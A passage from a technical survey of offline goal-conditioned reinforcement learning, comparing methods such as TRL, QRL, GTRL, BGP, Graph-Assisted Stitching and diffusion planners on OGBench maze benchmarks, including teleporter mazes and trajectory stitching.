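| Plain Monte Carlo | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| One-step TD | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| CRL | 62 | 1 | 0 |
| HIQL | 23 | 8 | 8 |
| QRL | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TDP | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| COE | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These scores come after one million training updates, a fifth of the number in the earlier study. The shorter training is probably why CRL and HIQL score below the 76% they both reached in that study with 100 million recorded steps.

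TRL beats one-step TD by a wide margin on all three tasks, but in the maze it only ties with plain Monte Carlo learning. The tie hides differences between the five test routes:

| Route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 71 | 87 | 44 | 94 | 99 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 64 | 87 | 83 | 78 | 84 |

TRL does better on three routes but scores 39 points lower on another. The maze results are therefore good evidence that a long chain of one-step backups does harm, but not that joining two estimates is better than fitting the recorded time directly. The evidence for that comes from the puzzles. A plausible reason for the difference is that the recorded humanoid already walks fairly directly to its goals, in runs long enough to contain a whole test route, so the recorded times are good targets. The recorded robot arm presses buttons without a set task, which leaves TRL much more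 room to find shorter routes to a goal.

This comparison also does not test stitching. In the maze, TRL, TD and Monte Carlo learning all took their goals for value learning from later in the same trajectory, so the TD method trained without the random goals that would let it carry values between trajectories.

Park and colleagues also ran TD learning with step lengths of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. Some did far better than one-step TD, but the best length varied from task to task. TRL matched the best one on each task without any step-length tuning, so its advantage over well-tuned multi-step TD is convenience more than a higher success rate.

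### Which devices matter

TRL needed an expectile of 0.7 in the giant humanoid maze, while plain averaging (an expectile of 0.5) worked well in the medium one. This fits the comparison with Monte Carlo learning, since a longer route has more places where one recording is faster than another.

Taking subgoals from the same trajectory also helps a great deal. When Park and colleagues drew subgoals at random from the whole dataset, performance fell sharply in the medium humanoid maze and on two robot-arm tasks. A random state is rarely on the way to the goal, so the product of the two estimates is usually far too low. A higher expectile could in principle pick out the few good subgoals, but it makes training unstable. TDP chose among only eight random states at a time in the maze, so the lack of a useful subgoal may have contributed to its failure as much as overestimation did.

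Park and colleagues turned off the extra weight on short segments (λ = 0) in all of the billion-step runs, so it did not contribute to those results. It often helped on robot-arm tasks, but that test did not include a maze.

### Ordinary mazes

TRL looks weaker in smaller mazes with OGBench's standard navigate data. The next table combines scores from Park and colleagues with the plain Monte Carlo and multi-step TD scores that Chowdhury and colleagues report for the same tasks. The goal in these tasks is a location, without a pose.

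| Maze | TRL | Plain Monte Carlo | Multi-step TD | CRL | QRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large | 33 | 4 | 31 | 33 | 7 |
| Ant, large | 46 | 39 | 55 | 85 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium | 57 | 49 | 60 | 72 | 18 |
| Humanoid, large | 8 | 6 | 20 | 28 | 3 |

TRL beats plain Monte Carlo learning in all four mazes, though only by a few points with the ant and the humanoid. CRL, also a Monte Carlo method, scores far higher than both with these two robots. Its contrastive loss seems to matter more here than whether a method joins segments or times them. Across ten OGBench tasks, TRL has the highest average of the methods Park and colleagues compared, 55% against 54% for GCIQL. Its narrow lead over GCIQL comes from these four mazes, where CRL's average is higher than either's. GCIQL's average is slightly higher than TRL's on the other six tasks, which involve robot arms and balls.

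### When no recording holds both start and goal

TRL restricts its subgoals to one trajectory, so its update rule cannot stitch trajectories together. In the crossing example, it learns from trajectory 1 that the value from S to J is 0.9, and from trajectory 2 that the value from J to G is 0.9. It never multiplies the two, because it updates a pair only if the goal comes after the state on the same trajectory, and G never follows S. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a start and goal that share no trajectory never receive a training target. The estimate for such a pair would never change in a table of values, and in a network it changes only through generalisation from other pairs.

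Scores on short recordings are indeed low. Chowdhury and colleagues report averages of 9.8% for TRL, 9.4% for plain Monte Carlo learning and 24.8% for QRL over five OGBench tasks with stitch data. Most of TRL's successes come from the medium humanoid maze, where it scores 36% and plain imitation also does fairly well. It scores at most 8% in any of the large mazes. QRL's scores are also uneven, at 84% with the point agent in the large maze and 18% or less on the other four tasks.

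### Why QRL works for a point but not for a humanoid

QRL can in principle join recordings that TRL cannot, yet with the humanoid it scores only 21% on the navigate data, even in the medium maze. Long routes can't be the main reason, since HIQL reaches 89% in that maze. The policy can't be the whole reason either, since CRL trains a single policy in much the same way and scores 60% on the same data.

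A better explanation is that QRL limits distances only along recorded steps, as Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) point out in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*. It pushes all other pairs of states as far apart as the network and the inequality allow. In PointMaze, a state is just a position, and a million recorded steps fill the corridors so densely that almost every position has a recorded one close by. The network gives nearby positions similar distances, which keeps QRL from pushing crossing recordings far apart.

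The humanoid's state consists of 69 numbers, so two recordings can pass through the same spot in different poses, with no recorded step linking them. Training then pushes the two states apart, even though the robot could move between them in a few steps. More data of the same kind would do little to fill such a large space, as QRL's 3% with a billion recorded steps suggests.

Giammarino and Qureshi replace the limit on recorded steps with a condition on the slope of the distance. From any state, moving one unit in the best direction must reduce the distance to the goal by one. The condition needs only states and goals, not recorded steps between them, so it applies at every sampled state. It assumes that the agent can move at the same speed in every direction, which is roughly true of a point but not of a walking robot. They therefore add a hierarchy of policies in their full method, Eik-HiQRL.

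Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, go further. Their method, ReQRL, computes the distance from the robot's horizontal position alone. From the recordings, it estimates how far the robot can travel in each direction within a short time, which is 1 step for the point, 12 for the ant and 48 for the humanoid, and limits the slope accordingly. It also estimates where the walls are from the places that no recording visits, and it penalises distances that would draw the agent into a wall. One policy picks a nearby position to aim for, and another walks there. The table gives their success rates in the giant mazes:

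| Giant maze | QRL | HIQL | Eik-HiQRL | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | 73 | 6 | 71 | 91 |
| Point, stitch | 59 | 0 | 60 | 81 |
| Ant, navigate | 0 | 7 | 56 | 77 |
| Ant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 41 | 67 |
| Humanoid, navigate | 1 | 18 | 80 | 86 |
| Humanoid, stitch | 0 | 3 | 66 | 79 |

With ReQRL, the humanoid does almost as well as the point, as one would expect if the extra 67 numbers in its state had been the obstacle. This isn't proof, because ReQRL also changes the limits on distance and the policies. Neither the two-level policy nor the quasimetric network is enough alone, since HIQL has such a policy and scores 3% with the humanoid's stitch data, while QRL has the network and scores 0%. ReQRL is also less general, because Yamada and colleagues chose the two coordinates knowing that the task was to reach a place. A task that depends on the robot's pose would need a different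 choice.

OTA achieved similar scores without a quasimetric, reaching 95% and 79% in the same tests with the humanoid in the giant maze. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas by training a quasimetric network with multi-step targets instead of single-step ones, and reports that the resulting policies can stitch and work on real robots.

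QRL's lead on PointMaze also depends on how researchers train it. In the large maze with navigate data, it scored 86% in OGBench and 88% in Yamada and colleagues' runs, but only 7% in Park and colleagues' tests of TRL. Park and colleagues sampled the training goals differently and trained the policy on a second network that copied QRL's distances. Either change could explain the low score. A policy that compares neighbouring positions must detect differences of about one step in a distance of several hundred steps, and an imperfect copy could easily lose them.

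## Teleporter mazes: joining segments when outcomes are random

TRL and QRL both assume that an action always has the same result, which isn't true in OGBench's teleport layout. The maze is the same size as the large one but contains two black holes. An ant that walks into either comes out at one of three exits with equal probability. One exit is a dead end from which the ant can't reach the goal. Park and colleagues built the layout to test whether an agent learns to avoid the black holes even though some recorded jumps ended well.

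### How luck gets into the values

In the data, a jump from a black hole to an exit looks like any other step. QRL therefore places the black hole about one step from all three exits, as if the ant could choose its exit, and TRL gives each jump the value γ. Either method can then join the jump to the best route onward, no matter how many other jumps ended in the dead end.

GCIVL and HIQL have a milder form of this error. Their expectile gives more weight to good recorded actions, but it also gives more weight to the lucky outcomes of a single action than to the unlucky ones, which biases value estimates upward. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) also points out this bias. GCIQL avoids it by first averaging over the outcomes of each action and applying the expectile only when it compares actions.

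Chowdhury and colleagues give a small example. The ant has a single action, which leads with equal chance to state A, one step from the goal, or to state B, ten steps from it. The whole journey takes either 2 or 11 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is the average of 0.99² and 0.99¹¹, which is 0.938. The divide-and-conquer rule behind TRL gives 0.99², or 0.980, as if the ant always landed at A. Converted into distances, that is 2 steps instead of 6.4. The one-step methods, applied to the same example, come out as follows:

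| Update rule | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| GCIQL (correct) | 0.938 |
| GCIVL, expectile 0.7 | 0.955 |
| GCIVL, expectile 0.9 | 0.972 |
| Divide and conquer | 0.980 |

The error does harm once the ant has an alternative to the gamble. A corridor that always leads to the goal in 5 steps is worth 0.951, which is more than the gamble's true value but less than all three overestimates. An agent that relied on any of these overestimates would therefore choose the gamble over the corridor.

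Hindsight relabelling adds to the error because it picks the goal after the outcome is known. Suppose B is a dead end, which lowers the correct value to 0.490. If training goals come only from later on the same trajectory, the goal appears only on trajectories that went through A. Every example that pairs the start with the goal is a success, so the method learns a value of 0.980. Plain Monte Carlo learning has the same problem. CRL largely avoids it because it estimates how often the goal follows the action, and every trajectory that went to B lowers that frequency.

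### Comparing the large and teleport mazes

These are the ant's success rates in the two mazes, from OGBench's 2024 tests:

| Method | Large, navigate | Teleport, navigate | Large, stitch | Teleport, stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 24 | 26 | 3 | 31 |
| GCIVL | 16 | 39 | 18 | 39 |
| GCIQL | 34 | 35 | 7 | 17 |
| QRL | 75 | 35 | 18 | 24 |
| CRL | 83 | 53 | 11 | 31 |
| HIQL | 91 | 42 | 67 | 36 |

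Park and colleagues conclude that optimistic bias hurts HIQL and QRL, and that CRL is more robust because it learns Monte Carlo values. The results with navigate data fit this explanation, since HIQL and QRL lose more than half their scores and CRL loses about a third. QRL's drop with the point agent, from 86% in the large maze to 4% in the teleport maze, also supports it.

GCIVL does not fit this explanation. It has the same bias as HIQL, yet its score rises from 16% in the large maze to 39% in the teleporter maze. GCIQL, which Park and colleagues describe as unbiased, stays level and ends up below GCIVL. A likely reason is that the teleporters help any method that couldn't cross the large maze, because an ant that enters a black hole by accident has some chance of coming out near its goal. Plain imitation (GCBC), which doesn't estimate values and so can't overestimate them, also improves,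 from 3% to 31% with stitch data. The teleporters therefore bring the scores of strong and weak methods closer together, and a method's fall partly reflects how high it scored in the large maze.

The two mazes may also differ in other ways, since mazes of equal size can have routes of different length and difficulty. Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by keeping one layout and varying the number of black holes from zero to four. They recorded new data for each version with the same random seed. With navigate data, HIQL did well without black holes and much worse as their number grew, so the randomness itself harms performance.

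With stitch data, HIQL failed when the maze had no black holes but succeeded about a third of the time when it had some. Bae and colleagues attribute these successes to chance. HIQL scores 67% with stitch data in the ordinary large maze, so the teleport layout seems harder for it even without black holes, though differences in the training setup could explain the gap.

Discounting may also cause some of the failures in the teleport maze. Suppose a safe route to the goal takes 300 steps, while a black hole leads with equal probability to one of three exits. One exit makes the whole journey 100 steps, another makes it 300, and the third is the dead end. With a discount factor of 0.99, which OGBench uses for this maze, the safe route is worth 0.049 and the black hole 0.138. An agent with perfect value estimates would therefore enter the black hole and fail a third of the time, although the benchmark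 allows 1,000 steps and does not reward speed. With a discount factor of 0.999, the safe route is worth 0.741 and the black hole 0.549, so the same agent would take the safe route. Retraining the same methods with a higher discount factor would show how many failures come from discounting too heavily.

### Adding a one-step target to divide and conquer

Chowdhury and colleagues published Grounded Transitive RL (GTRL) in September 2026 to fix two faults in TRL's rule. They prove that when outcomes are random, applying the rule repeatedly leads to a value of γ^*d*, where *d* is the fewest steps the journey could take if every outcome were favorable. This value is too high unless some policy is certain to arrive in exactly *d* steps.

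More data does not help, because a single lucky jump in the recordings is enough to create the shortcut, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain every possible lucky jump. The proof assumes a table of values and a true maximum over subgoals. TRL uses an expectile of 0.7 instead of a true maximum, which probably makes the error smaller in practice.

The error comes from the value given to a single step. Joining segments is still sound when outcomes are random, because an agent can go to a subgoal first and then on to the goal. The product of the two segments' correct values therefore never exceeds the correct value of the whole journey.

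The other fault is the one that keeps TRL from stitching: it never trains a pair of start and goal that no trajectory connects. One-step TD learning corrects both, since its target averages over the outcomes of an action and needs only one recorded step and a goal. GTRL adds it to TRL as follows:

1. It draws half of the training goals from anywhere in the dataset and the rest from later on the same trajectory.
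2. For a goal from anywhere, the target is γ times the estimated value of the next recorded state and action. GTRL fits it with a plain average.
3. For a goal on the same trajectory, it computes both this target and TRL's product of two estimates, and uses the larger. Here it keeps the expectile of 0.7, because choosing the best way to split a route is legitimate.
4. It weights each goal on the same trajectory by *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) / (γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′, *g*)), which compares the value before the outcome with the value after it.

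In the dead-end example, the weight for landing at A is 0.490/0.980, or one half, so the lucky example counts half as much. Without randomness, the weight is 1. GTRL limits the weights to between one half and two before rescaling them. The weights come from the network that is still learning, so its errors affect them too.

When Chowdhury and colleagues used an expectile of 0.7 for every goal instead of two different expectiles, success fell by 40 points in the large humanoid maze, by 25 in the large ant maze and by about 9 on two teleport tasks.

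They also prove that GTRL's values lie between the behavioural value and the value of the luckiest route. TRL's rule has the same upper limit, so this guarantees that GTRL is no more optimistic than TRL, but not that it is less optimistic. Choosing the larger of two targets could preserve some of the bias.

The nineteen test tasks give these average success rates:

| Type of task | Number | TRL | Best other earlier method | GTRL |
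|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport mazes | 4 | 32.5 | 38.0 (GCIVL) | 42.2 |
| Stitch data | 5 | 9.8 | 24.8 (QRL) | 35.2 |
| No randomness, long recordings | 10 | 55.2 | 53.5 (GCIQL) | 72.7 |

GTRL has the highest average in each group, but it gains least over TRL on the teleport tasks, where random outcomes matter most. The largest single-task gains are in ordinary mazes with navigate data. In the large maze, success rises from 33% to 79% for the point, from 46% to 87% for the ant and from 8% to 41% for the humanoid. Without the goals from other trajectories, GTRL lost up to 61 points on tasks without randomness and up to 20 on teleport tasks. Reweighting the hindsight goals helped on the teleport tasks and made little difference elsewhere. Training every pair of start and goal therefore seems to account for more of GTRL's success than correcting for luck.

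The comparison leaves out HIQL, which averages 42% on the same five stitch tasks in OGBench's 2024 tests, above GTRL's 35%. GCIVL, despite its known bias, averages 42% on the four teleport tasks in those tests, level with GTRL. These comparisons are rough because Chowdhury and colleagues used the OGBench task variants that give only a location as the goal.

### Planning around the teleporters

Bae and colleagues (October 2026) identify a similar problem. They call a route a "path mirage" if it looks reliable only because it worked by luck in some recordings. Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP), looks for places where the future is uncertain and accounts for them when planning a route.

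A network first learns to predict the next five actions and states in the recordings. BGP takes the states where these predictions are most uncertain and groups them into 50 to 200 landmarks, which tend to lie at junctions and near teleporters. It evaluates a connection from one landmark to another using all the places that recordings went after reaching the second landmark, and how far each is from the goal. If one of those places has no route to the goal, BGP treats the connection as very long or removes it. A standard shortest-path search then finds a series of landmarks, and HIQL's two policies move the ant from each landmark to the next.

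BGP estimates the distance to the goal by adding up HIQL's values for short hops between landmarks, which are more accurate than a single value for the whole journey. It also trains those values on short stretches of each recording, so fewer random jumps fall within each one.

In the teleport maze, BGP gets the ant to its goal 90% of the time with navigate data, 92% with stitch data and 93% with explore data. The best of the 2024 methods for the ant with navigate data was CRL, at 53%. BGP gets the point to its goal 99% of the time with navigate data and 98% with stitch data. Bae and colleagues report BGP's scores with the best settings they found in a search, which inflates the scores somewhat. They estimate that one randomly chosen configuration would average 65% on the ant's navigate data, though with a very wide range.

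Planning on a map is not enough by itself. Graph-Assisted Stitching also searches a graph, and it reaches 96% with the ant's stitch data in the large maze but only 39% in the teleport maze. Removing parts of BGP shows which of them matter, here averaged over the ant's navigate and stitch data:

| Version of BGP | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91 |
| Uncertainty over one step instead of five | 87 |
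| Training on whole recordings | 84 |
| Random landmarks | 69 |
| One long-range value as the distance to the goal | 47 |
| Ordinary connection costs, which ignore later branches | 44 |

With ordinary costs, the planned routes run through the teleporters and often fail. Checking the later branches helps little if the distances come from HIQL's long-range values, presumably because those values don't show clearly enough that a dead end has no way out.

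GTRL and BGP both treat the random step as the source of the problem, and both still join short estimates to cover long distances. GTRL averages over the random step's outcomes, so with the discount factor of 0.99 that it uses on all four teleport tasks, it can still choose a gamble over a long safe route. BGP rejects a connection if any of its outcomes is a dead end. This difference may explain much of the gap between their averages on those tasks, 95% for BGP and 42% for GTRL, although BGP's map also helps it in mazes without teleporters.

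BGP's rule suits a benchmark that scores only whether the agent reaches the goal, in a maze where most goals have a safe route. It would work less well where every route carries a small risk of getting stuck, because a strict version of the rule would reject them all.

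## Graph-Assisted Stitching: searching a map of recorded states

BGP's map of landmarks builds on an older idea. An agent that is reliable only over short distances can store some of the states from its recordings, estimate which are close together, and search for a route from one to the next. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) did this with a replay buffer, the store of past experience from which many agents learn. Graph-Assisted Stitching (GAS), published in 2025, applies the idea to fixed recordings.

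### From values to a map

The 2019 method first trains a policy and a value function with a reward of −1 per step and no discount, so that each value is minus a number of steps. It then plans as follows:

1. It takes recorded states as the nodes of a graph.
2. It links one node to another if the predicted distance between them is below a limit, and uses that distance as the length of the link.
3. It adds the start and the goal, and finds the shortest path between them with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search method.
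4. It gives the policy the next node on the path as its goal.

In simulated houses seen through a camera, this method reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while every method it was compared with got much worse with distance. In simple two-dimensional mazes, it reached goals more than 100 steps away, using a policy that could reach only nearby goals by itself.

Like BGP, this method adds up short estimates instead of relying on one long one. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured the benefit in a medium point maze where the agent sees only images. A network turns each image into a code, and the distance between two codes estimates how far apart the places are. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true walking distance close to the goal, but only 0.17 far from it. Counting the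 links on the shortest path through a graph of the same codes gave 0.69.

### One false link can ruin the plan

A shortest-path search favors links whose distances are underestimated, much as a maximum over subgoals favors overestimated values. If the network estimates that two points on opposite sides of a wall are 5 steps apart, when the route around the wall takes 600, nearly every planned path from one side to the other will use that link. The agent then walks into the wall, and replanning does not help because the false link is still in the graph.

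Eysenbach and colleagues call such links "wormholes". A graph of 2,000 nodes has about two million pairs, so even one error per million pairs would produce about two wormholes. To make them rarer, the researchers trained several value networks and combined their predictions. This raised success by 10–20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

Accepting fewer links has its own cost, as Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found in the giant ant maze with stitch data. In one experiment they linked each of 4,000 recorded states to its nearest neighbours in a straight line, ignoring walls, and let HIQL's policies follow the path:

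| Neighbours linked to each state | Attempts with no path to the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 29% |
| 20 | 0% | 67% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% |

With too few links the map falls into separate pieces, and with too many it contains shortcuts through walls.

### How GAS builds its map

Baek, Park and colleagues, who introduced GAS in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, build the map in a learned space instead of the maze's own coordinates. These are the steps, with their settings for the ant:

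1. **Learn the space.** A network ψ turns each state into a code of 32 numbers. It trains as a value function, *V*(*s*, *g*) = −‖ψ(*s*) − ψ(*g*)‖, with one-step TD updates and −1/0 rewards. The straight-line distance between two codes then approximates the number of steps between the states. Over a third of the training goals come from anywhere in the dataset, so values can pass between recordings.
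2. **Filter the states.** For each state, GAS compares two directions in this space. One points to where the ant was 8 steps later, and the other to the first later state at least 8 units away. They agree if the ant was walking efficiently. GAS keeps a state only if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.99, which leaves 2–8% of the data.
3. **Group them.** A state joins the nearest group if that group's centre is within 4 units, and otherwise starts a new group. The average code of each group becomes a node.
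4. **Link the nodes.** GAS links any two nodes at most 8 units apart.
5. **Train a policy for short distances.** The policy learns from all the recordings, including the states that the filter removed. Its input is a direction in the learned space, and its reward at every step is the progress made in that direction, so this part of the problem no longer has a sparse reward. It also learns to stay close to the recorded actions.
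6. **Search and walk.** Dijkstra's algorithm computes the distance from every node to the goal. At each step, the agent looks at the nodes within 8 units and heads for the one that gives the shortest total route.

The search makes up for the learned space's tendency to understate long distances. In the giant maze, GAS uses a discount factor of 0.995, so even with perfect training, no two codes could be more than 200 units apart. States 8 steps apart would be 7.9 units apart, but states 1,000 steps apart would be only 199 units apart. If the search covers those 1,000 steps with 125 links of 8 steps each, the link lengths add up to 983 units.

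### Two trajectories that meet in one node

Suppose the learned space has two dimensions instead of 32. Trajectory 1 passes through S at (0, 0), J₁ at (6, 0) and X at (12, 0). Trajectory 2 passes through Y at (6, −6), J₂ at (6, 2) and G at (6, 8). The trajectories share no states.

J₁ and J₂ are only 2 units apart, so GAS groups them into one node, J, at their average position, (6, 1). The other four states are too far from any centre to join a group, so each becomes its own node. S is 6.1 units from J, and J is 7 units from G, so GAS links both pairs. It doesn't link S and G directly because they are 10 units apart. The shortest path from S to G therefore runs through J and is 13.1 units long.

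The agent heads towards J, much as in trajectory 1. As soon as it is within 8 units of G, it turns towards G, so it never has to match either recording exactly.

The network still has to generalise between the two recordings, since J₁ and J₂ must get similar codes, but only over a short distance. If it gave similar codes to states on opposite sides of a wall, one node would represent both places, and no later step would correct the error.

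### The scores

Baek and colleagues ran four random seeds on each dataset, with 50 attempts at each of five goals. They compared GAS with seven other methods using coordinates and joint angles as input, and with five using images. The most informative comparison is with HHILP, which uses the same kind of learned space but has an upper policy that proposes subgoals, as in HIQL.

| Ant maze, success rate (%) | CRL | HIQL | HHILP | GAS |
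|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant, navigate | 15 | 67 | 53 | 78 |
| Giant, stitch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 88 |
| Large, explore | 0 | 3 | 2 | 94 |
| Giant with images, navigate | 43 | 34 | 42 | 59 |
| Giant with images, stitch | 0 | 1 | 4 | 56 |
| Large with images, explore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

In the giant maze with stitch data, HHILP fails completely and GAS reaches 88%, so a learned distance is not enough without the search. The two methods also train their lower policies differently, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, since HHILP scores 96% in the medium maze with stitch data.

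Scores are lower with images, which Baek and colleagues attribute to poor image representations. They plan to add better methods for learning these representations.

They also changed one part of GAS at a time:

| Version | Giant, navigate | Giant, stitch | Large, explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78 | 88 | 94 |
| No filter | 63 | 75 | 75 |
| Distance setting of 4 instead of 8 | 74 | 81 | 98 |
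| Distance setting of 16 | 64 | 69 | 90 |
| Policy trained on subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead | 75 | 86 | 91 |
| Policy trained on random directions | 23 | 5 | 84 |

The filter is useful, but GAS reaches 75% on giant stitch data without it, far above any of the other methods. Training the policy on random directions hurts performance much more than removing the filter, because the recorded action is then unrelated to the direction the policy is supposed to take, so imitating it teaches the wrong thing. The drop in performance is small on the explore data, probably because GAS gives imitation a hundred times less weight there.

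### Adding search to a finished agent

Opryshko and colleagues found that search can help a trained agent without further training. Their main method, TTGS, converts the agent's values into step counts and builds a graph from 4,000 randomly chosen recorded states. The agent's policy then follows the path that the search finds through the graph.

TTGS keeps long links but penalizes them. If a link's predicted length *x* is at least τ, its weight in the search is *x* × 1000^(*x*/τ). With τ set to 12, as for HIQL in the giant ant maze with stitch data, a 12-step link has a weight of 12,000 and a 24-step link has a weight of 24 million. The search will therefore use a long link only if no chain of short ones exists. When the researchers deleted the long links instead, 99% of attempts in that maze had no path to the goal, and success fell from 79% to 2%.

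This table gives success rates before and after adding the search, in the giant mazes with stitch data:

| Body | HIQL | GCIQL | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 → 81 | 0 → 98 | 43 → 87 |
| Ant | 1 → 79 | 0 → 33 | 35 → 71 |
| Humanoid | 4 → 78 | 0 → 0 | 82 → 89 |

HIQL's networks are identical before and after, which is further evidence that its long-range values held it back, not its short-range skills. GCIQL's humanoid gains nothing because its policy is unreliable even over short distances. In the failed attempts that Opryshko and colleagues inspected, the agent usually got stuck or overshot near a subgoal, and the planned path was rarely the problem.

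With the ant's navigate data, where single recordings can contain whole routes, search raises HIQL only from 65% to 66% in the giant maze.

### Later results and weak points

BGP matches GAS's 88% on the ant's giant stitch data. In the table Bae and colleagues published with BGP, the method also beats GAS by 88% to 78% on giant navigate data and by 72% to 56% on giant stitch data with images. With the humanoid, OTA plus TTGS reaches 93% on the giant navigate data and 89% on the giant stitch data, compared with 86% and 82% for GAS.

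GAS is sensitive to its settings. When Opryshko and colleagues used the ant's settings for every body, GAS succeeded in at most 14% of attempts with the humanoid in the giant maze and at most 5% with the point. TTGS, also with one group of settings, succeeded in at least 68% of attempts on the same four datasets. Sensitivity to settings matters in offline learning because testing many settings on the robot may be impossible. Poor settings may not fully explain GAS's low success rates, because Bae and colleagues followed the published tuning procedure and still got only 3% and 0% with the point.

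GAS also cannot represent a one-way connection, because a straight-line distance is the same in both directions. Teleporters are one-way, which may contribute to its low scores in the teleport maze. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) compares graph searches that use symmetric and directed distances on D4RL-style ant mazes. Directed distances raised the two scores in the "ultra" maze from 63 to 79 and from 65 to 74, but made no difference on large-play.

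### What the map has to contain

GAS plans in a more literal sense than HIQL because it compares whole routes before the agent moves. A researcher can draw the chosen route and check whether it crosses any walls. But the long-range reasoning comes from Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm, and the networks only have to judge and cover about 8 steps at a time. A high score in the giant maze is therefore evidence that the short-range skills are very reliable and that the map covers the maze.

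Storing that map takes little memory. For the giant stitch data, GAS keeps 1,966 nodes of 32 numbers each, which is fewer numbers than the weights in a single hidden layer of one of its networks. TTGS keeps 0.4% of the recorded states. A more serious requirement is that the recordings cover the states between the start and the goal. On four robot-arm tasks they contain few such states, so TTGS improved GCIQL by at most 2 percentage points. On another robot-arm task, which uses images, Lei and colleagues report 96% for QHyer, which does no search, and 54% for GAS.

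Links between recordings are also riskier when the agent has to move objects. Sakib and colleagues studied a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. Two images from different recordings could look alike even though the block was in noticeably different positions and no recorded push led from one to the other. Adding a penalty for switching between recordings raised success from 30% to 71%.

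An agent's ability to estimate short distances may carry over to a new maze, though it needs a new map. Eysenbach and colleagues trained their agent in 100 simulated houses and tested it in 22 new ones, after giving it 1,000 random observations from each new house to use as nodes. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of those 20 steps away. The policy without search reached less than 20% of the goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20.

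## Diffusion planners that generate and join path segments

Graph search assembles a route from recorded states, whereas a diffusion planner uses a network to generate a new sequence of states from the start to the goal, which a controller then follows. The planner learns only from the recordings, not the reward, so it doesn't need to propagate a faint reward signal back over thousands of steps. However, the generated route may pass through a wall or require a movement the robot cannot make.

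### Turning noise into a route

To make a training example, the algorithm takes a stretch τ of a recorded trajectory, such as 160 successive positions, and mixes it with random noise ε:

τᵢ = √αᵢ τ + √(1 − αᵢ) ε

The noise level *i* ranges from barely noticeable noise (αᵢ near 1) to almost pure noise (αᵢ near 0). The network learns to predict ε from the noisy sequence and its noise level. To generate a plan, the planner starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise until the sequence resembles a recorded trajectory. Lee and Choi (2025) point out in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* that generating all the states together avoids the errors that accumulate when a model predicts one state after another.

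A planner can fit the plan to the task by overwriting its first state with the start and its last with the goal after every denoising round. Researchers call this inpainting, after the technique of filling in the missing part of a picture. The controller is often an inverse dynamics model, a network trained on recorded movement that takes the current state and a planned state slightly ahead and outputs an action.

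Janner, Du and colleagues introduced the first well-known planner of this kind, Diffuser, in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022). Diffuser beat the hand-written controller on all three Maze2D layouts and did equally well when the goal varied. However, *AdaptDiffuser* (2023) shows a long route in the large layout for which Diffuser finds no workable plan. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) presents a method for detecting and refining infeasible plans, which improved Diffuser on five of six tasks, most notably in the large maze.

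Maze2D is also a weak test of stitching. In the recorded data, the ball keeps rolling from one goal to the next, so a window of a few hundred steps may well contain a whole test route.

### Why short recordings give short plans

A diffusion planner generates sequences like those it trained on. In the crossing example, a plan from S to G must start at a state from one trajectory and end at a state from the other, a pair that never occurs in training. Plans longer than the training sequences are harder still, because the network was not trained on any sequence of that length.

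Lee and Choi show the effect with Hierarchical Diffuser, which generates waypoints 26 steps apart and then fills in the states between them. The ant's stitch recordings last 200 steps, so they had the planner generate 101-step plans, although the longest route in the giant maze takes about 1,000 steps. The planner succeeded 71% of the time in the medium maze, 36% in the large one and never in the giant one. Decision Diffuser, which generates the whole route at once, scored 0, 30 and 0 in the three point mazes that Ghugare and colleagues had split into regions.

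### Generating overlapping segments together

Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025) introduced CompDiffuser in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*. CompDiffuser makes a long plan out of several short segments. One network generates all the segments, and each depends only on its neighbours.

Training needs only short recordings. The algorithm adds noise to a recorded stretch twice, independently. The network then cleans up the first copy with the opening and closing parts of the second as hints. In other examples it gets the true start or end state as a hint. At test time, CompDiffuser works as follows:

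1. It creates a chosen number of segments, each of them pure noise.
2. It removes a little noise from the first segment, using the start state and the opening of the second segment as hints.
3. It does the same for each later segment in turn. The hints are the end of the segment before, which is already slightly cleaner, and the opening of the segment after. The last segment gets the goal instead of a successor.
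4. It repeats these rounds until no noise remains, then blends the overlapping parts.
5. It generates a batch of such plans and keeps the one whose overlaps agree best.

In the large ant maze, five segments of 160 states make a plan of 584, so neighbouring segments share 54 states. The planner joins the segments at these shared states. In the crossing example, with two segments of two states each, the first has to begin at S and the second has to end at G. The state they share must be J, because only J fits the recordings on both sides. The planner therefore connects S to G without passing any value back from G to S.

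The table gives success rates in the medium, large and giant mazes. Generative Skill Chaining (GSC) is an earlier method that also joins short segments at test time.

| Body and data | HIQL | GSC | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
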